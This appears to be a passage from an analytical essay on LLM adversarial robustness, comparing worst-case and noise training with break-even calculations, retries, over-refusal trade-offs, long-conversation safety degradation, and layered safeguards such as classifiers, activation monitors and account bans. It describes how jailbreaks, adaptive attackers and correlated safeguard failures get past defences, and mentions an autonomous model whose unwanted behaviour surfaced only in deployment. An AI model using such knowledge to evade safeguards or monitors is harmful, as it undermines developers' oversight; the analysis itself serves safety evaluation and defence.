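Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge of the model and possible inputs, as well as who moves first and whether the game repeats. An attacker at a chat window can type anything but can't edit embeddings. They usually want a usable answer to a particular request, and they can keep trying while the developer updates the model in response. Training against embedding attacks or 20-token suffixes doesn't match these conditions and leaves gaps, such as R2D2's weakness against fluent rewordings.

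That objection is to unrealistic perturbation sets, so it doesn't weaken the case for worst-case training against realistic ones. Gilmer and colleagues exempt earlier work on spam and malware, where people really do attack the filters. The same exemption now applies to chatbots, which people also attack.

Worst-case progress is also hard to measure. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, point out that useful mathematical guarantees for language models are mostly out of reach and that automated attacks are weak. An attack with no limit on how much it changes an image can always fool an image classifier, so if it fails, the test is faulty. But unlimited automated attacks on a language model can fail even when people can break the model by hand. A falling attack success rate may therefore mean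 that the model is better or only that the attack is poor.

Some proprietary models became resistant to published adversarial suffixes that had once worked on them, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the developer had improved the model or added a filter. Schwinn and colleagues suggest starting with simpler problems, such as a model that reveals a key only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. The tester then knows that a successful prompt exists and can check whether an attack finds it. They concede that such tests could miss important weaknesses, such as vulnerability to past-tense and polite rewordings, which was discovered by people rather than automated attacks.

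Defenders of worst-case training can reply that rare natural failures are hard to measure too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in every million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector finds 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages. For every million messages, it would produce 450 correct flags and about 1,000 false ones, so a failure rate calculated from the flagged messages would be based mostly on messages without these signs.

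### A break-even calculation

The choice between two models can depend on how common attacks are. Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 0.1% of ordinary users' noisy requests and 60% of attacks, while model B does so for 0.5% and 10%. This example leaves out over-refusals for now and assumes that every harmful answer does the same harm.

If 1% of a million requests are attacks, A fails on 990 ordinary requests and 6,000 attacks, a total of 6,990. B fails on 4,950 ordinary requests and 1,000 attacks, a total of 5,950. If only 0.5% are attacks, A has fewer failures, with 3,995 to B's 5,475.

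To find the point at which they are equal, let $a$ be the share of requests that are attacks, which makes the traffic a mixture like Huber's. Let $u$ be a model's failure rate on ordinary requests, $v$ its failure rate on attacks, and $s$ the harm from a successful attack relative to an ordinary failure. The expected harm per request is $(1-a)u+a\,s\,v$, so B is better when

$$\frac{a}{1-a}>\frac{u_B-u_A}{s\,(v_A-v_B)}$$

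If the harms are equal, the right-hand side is 0.4/50, so B is better once attacks exceed about 0.8% of requests. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to about 0.08%, or one request in 1,250.

The share of attacks and B's failure rate are both uncertain. A model that fails 60% of the time attracts more attackers than one that fails 10% of the time, so a developer who measures the share while running B would underestimate what A would face. B's 10% may also be too low, since adaptive attackers have often broken defences that looked strong against older attacks. If the true rate is 55%, the threshold with equal harm rises from 0.8% to about 7%.

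Adding up harm doesn't work for what Christiano calls a catastrophe, because one failure is too many. B would be the better model at almost any share of attacks, but neither model would be acceptable. Ten independent attacks on B have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping the chance of any success in a million attacks below 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 100 million.

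### Retries and over-refusal

The case for B is weaker when attackers can try again. In the table, attempts are assumed to be independent, each attacker's series of attempts counts as one request, and the harm is counted once.

| Attempts per attacker | Success against A | Success against B | Threshold, equal harm | Threshold, tenfold harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 94% | 27% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
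| 10 | 99.99% | 65% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 88% | 3.2% | 0.33% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 99.5% | 44% | 7% |

*Share of attackers above which model B does less harm*

A few retries increase B's advantage, because A fails almost at once and B usually doesn't. With 50 attempts, nearly every attacker succeeds against either model, and B's additional failures in ordinary use bring almost no benefit. Worst-case training that only lowers the success rate per attempt is most useful when something else limits the number of attempts, such as a rule that suspends suspicious accounts. These results assume that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If B instead always fails on one harmful request in ten and never on the others, repetition doesn't help the attacker, and the first row applies for any number of attempts.

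Over-refusal raises the threshold. Suppose B also refuses an additional 2% of ordinary users' requests, and each needless refusal does a tenth as much harm as a harmful answer. The refusals add the equivalent of 0.2 percentage points to B's ordinary failure rate. With one attempt per attacker and equal harm, the threshold rises from 0.8% to 1.2%. If B refuses an additional 10%, the threshold rises to 2.7%.

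The same calculation can be applied to two real models. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, tested GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards in place, on biology requests. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra allowed only 95.3% of benign requests, down from 99% for Sol. If a harmful answer and a needless refusal were equally bad, Astra would be better than Sol only if more than 18% of biology requests were harmful. If a harmful answer is a thousand times worse, the threshold is about 0.02%, or one request in 4,500. These thresholds are only illustrative, because SecureBio's test requests aren't a sample of real traffic, but they depend heavily on a ratio of harms that nobody can measure precisely.

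### Failures in long conversations

Some of the most serious failures happen without an attacker. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The model might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that violates its safeguards, even though the user isn't looking for a weakness in the model.

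OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That is 1,500 people for every million users, so there are many of these conversations even though they are a small share of traffic.

Random character edits can't represent failures that build up over a long conversation. Every message may be spelt perfectly, and the difficulty comes from the accumulated text, which includes the model's own replies, so a slip in one answer becomes part of the input for the next. To reproduce that, a tester has to run whole conversations with the model, because adding typos to a fixed list of prompts leaves out the interaction.

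Noise training also trains the wrong behavior for these cases, because it rewards a model for giving the same response however the wording changes. In a long conversation, the correct response to the same words can depend on what came before. A question about a common medicine is usually harmless, but after an hour of messages about despair it may need a very different answer, and a model that ignored those messages and answered as usual would sometimes be dangerously wrong.

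OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training meant to fix this. It also introduces "safety summaries", short temporary notes that carry warning signs between conversations. In tests that simulated high-risk situations, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI gives no starting rates, so the figures don't show how often the model still fails. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

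### Which defences developers build into the model

Developers train a model to judge requests and answers, then surround it with other safeguards. OpenAI's training method for GPT-5, from *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, includes severity directly in the objective. One grader scores an answer's helpfulness $h$ and another its safety $s$, both from 0 to 1, and the reward is

$$r=h\cdot s$$

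A severe violation gets a reward of zero however helpful it is, while a borderline one loses only part of its reward. A bare refusal also scores poorly because it isn't helpful, so the model learns to explain its refusals or offer a safe alternative. The formula accounts only for how severe each answer's violation is, so the influence of rare prompts on the model still depends on how often they occur in training.

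For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added adversarial training against jailbreaks. It also trained a stricter refusal boundary that it can switch on for accounts it considers high-risk. The same model can therefore apply different standards to different users, which a single average over all traffic wouldn't capture.

Other safeguards operate outside the model's trained refusals. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model reviews them and can block an answer. Other classifiers monitor the model's internal activations and can pause an answer during another check. OpenAI trains the model's biology refusals separately from these classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. If the model wrongly answers 10% of attacks and a classifier misses 10% of attacks, 1% get through when the errors are independent, but 10% get through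 when the same attacks fool both.

Anthropic divides the work in a similar way. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the company's system card, the two products are the same model, but Fable has added classifiers. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists the topics that Fable 5's classifiers flag, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Fable 5 can refuse a flagged request or pass it to a less capable model. Both companies have concentrated these extra checks on subjects where a failure could do exceptional harm, even though few requests involve those subjects.

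A change outside the model can also be quicker than retraining. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had become worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm, and dealt with most of the problem by updating the system prompt on claude.ai.

Account limits address patterns that don't show up in a single prompt. Repeated suspicious requests can lead OpenAI to monitor an account more closely, restrict it or ban it. OpenAI is less worried about a single biology answer that gets past one safeguard, because it expects that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If each successful answer carried a 20% chance of a ban, only 13% of attackers would obtain ten answers from one account, though some could open another.

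Accounts can also reduce over-refusal. Security professionals need to write exploits to test their own systems, and the text of their requests may look just like an attacker's. In one test, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a proof-of-concept exploit by default and 92% with the settings for vetted defenders. Legitimate users without that access are more likely to be delayed or blocked. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the extra checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

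### How developers test ordinary traffic and attacks

Developers report several measures because no single number captures how a model responds to both users and attackers. Anthropic publishes separate results for harmful requests in single prompts, benign requests and longer conversations. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused benign requests but gave undesirable responses to single harmful prompts somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, a difference that a combined score could have hidden.

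OpenAI's "Production Benchmarks" contain conversations representative of difficult examples from real use. OpenAI runs them without the outer safeguards to see how the model itself behaves. The error rates don't apply to average traffic, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that earlier models handled badly. The conversations may well include natural noise, but the scores don't separate it from other causes of failure.

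The tests of known attacks use a fixed set of adversarial prompts. Astra resisted 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 59.0%. On one set of biology prompts, the figures were 97.3% and 5.8%. These gaps exaggerate the improvement, because attacking models wrote the prompts to break older models. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used in training, so that OpenAI could check whether Astra had just learned to recognize its training attacks.

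A third kind of test uses attackers who adapt to the model's replies over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. This is close to a worst-case measure, though it covers only the attackers in the test.

The tests of long mental-health conversations use simulated users and a more lenient measure, the share of the model's replies that comply with policy. If 99% of replies are safe and errors are independent, only 37% of conversations with 100 replies are safe throughout. For a user in a crisis, one bad reply may matter more than the average compliance rate.

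OpenAI's October 2025 figures can be used to compare hard tests with real use. The table shows how one GPT-5 update affected responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards.

| Topic | Failures on the hard test | Reduction on the hard test | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
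| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

Improvement on difficult cases carried over to ordinary use, but on two of the three topics the improvement was smaller there. The estimates for ordinary use are uncertain, and the self-harm estimate also includes the effect of other safeguards introduced at the same time. Clinicians who rated such responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

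Even a broad set of tests can miss a failure. In 2026 OpenAI described an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, whose unwanted behaviour appeared only in actual use. The company paused access, based new tests on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access under monitoring. Learning from failures this way is reasonable if they do little damage before the pause, which is the condition in Christiano's low-stakes case.
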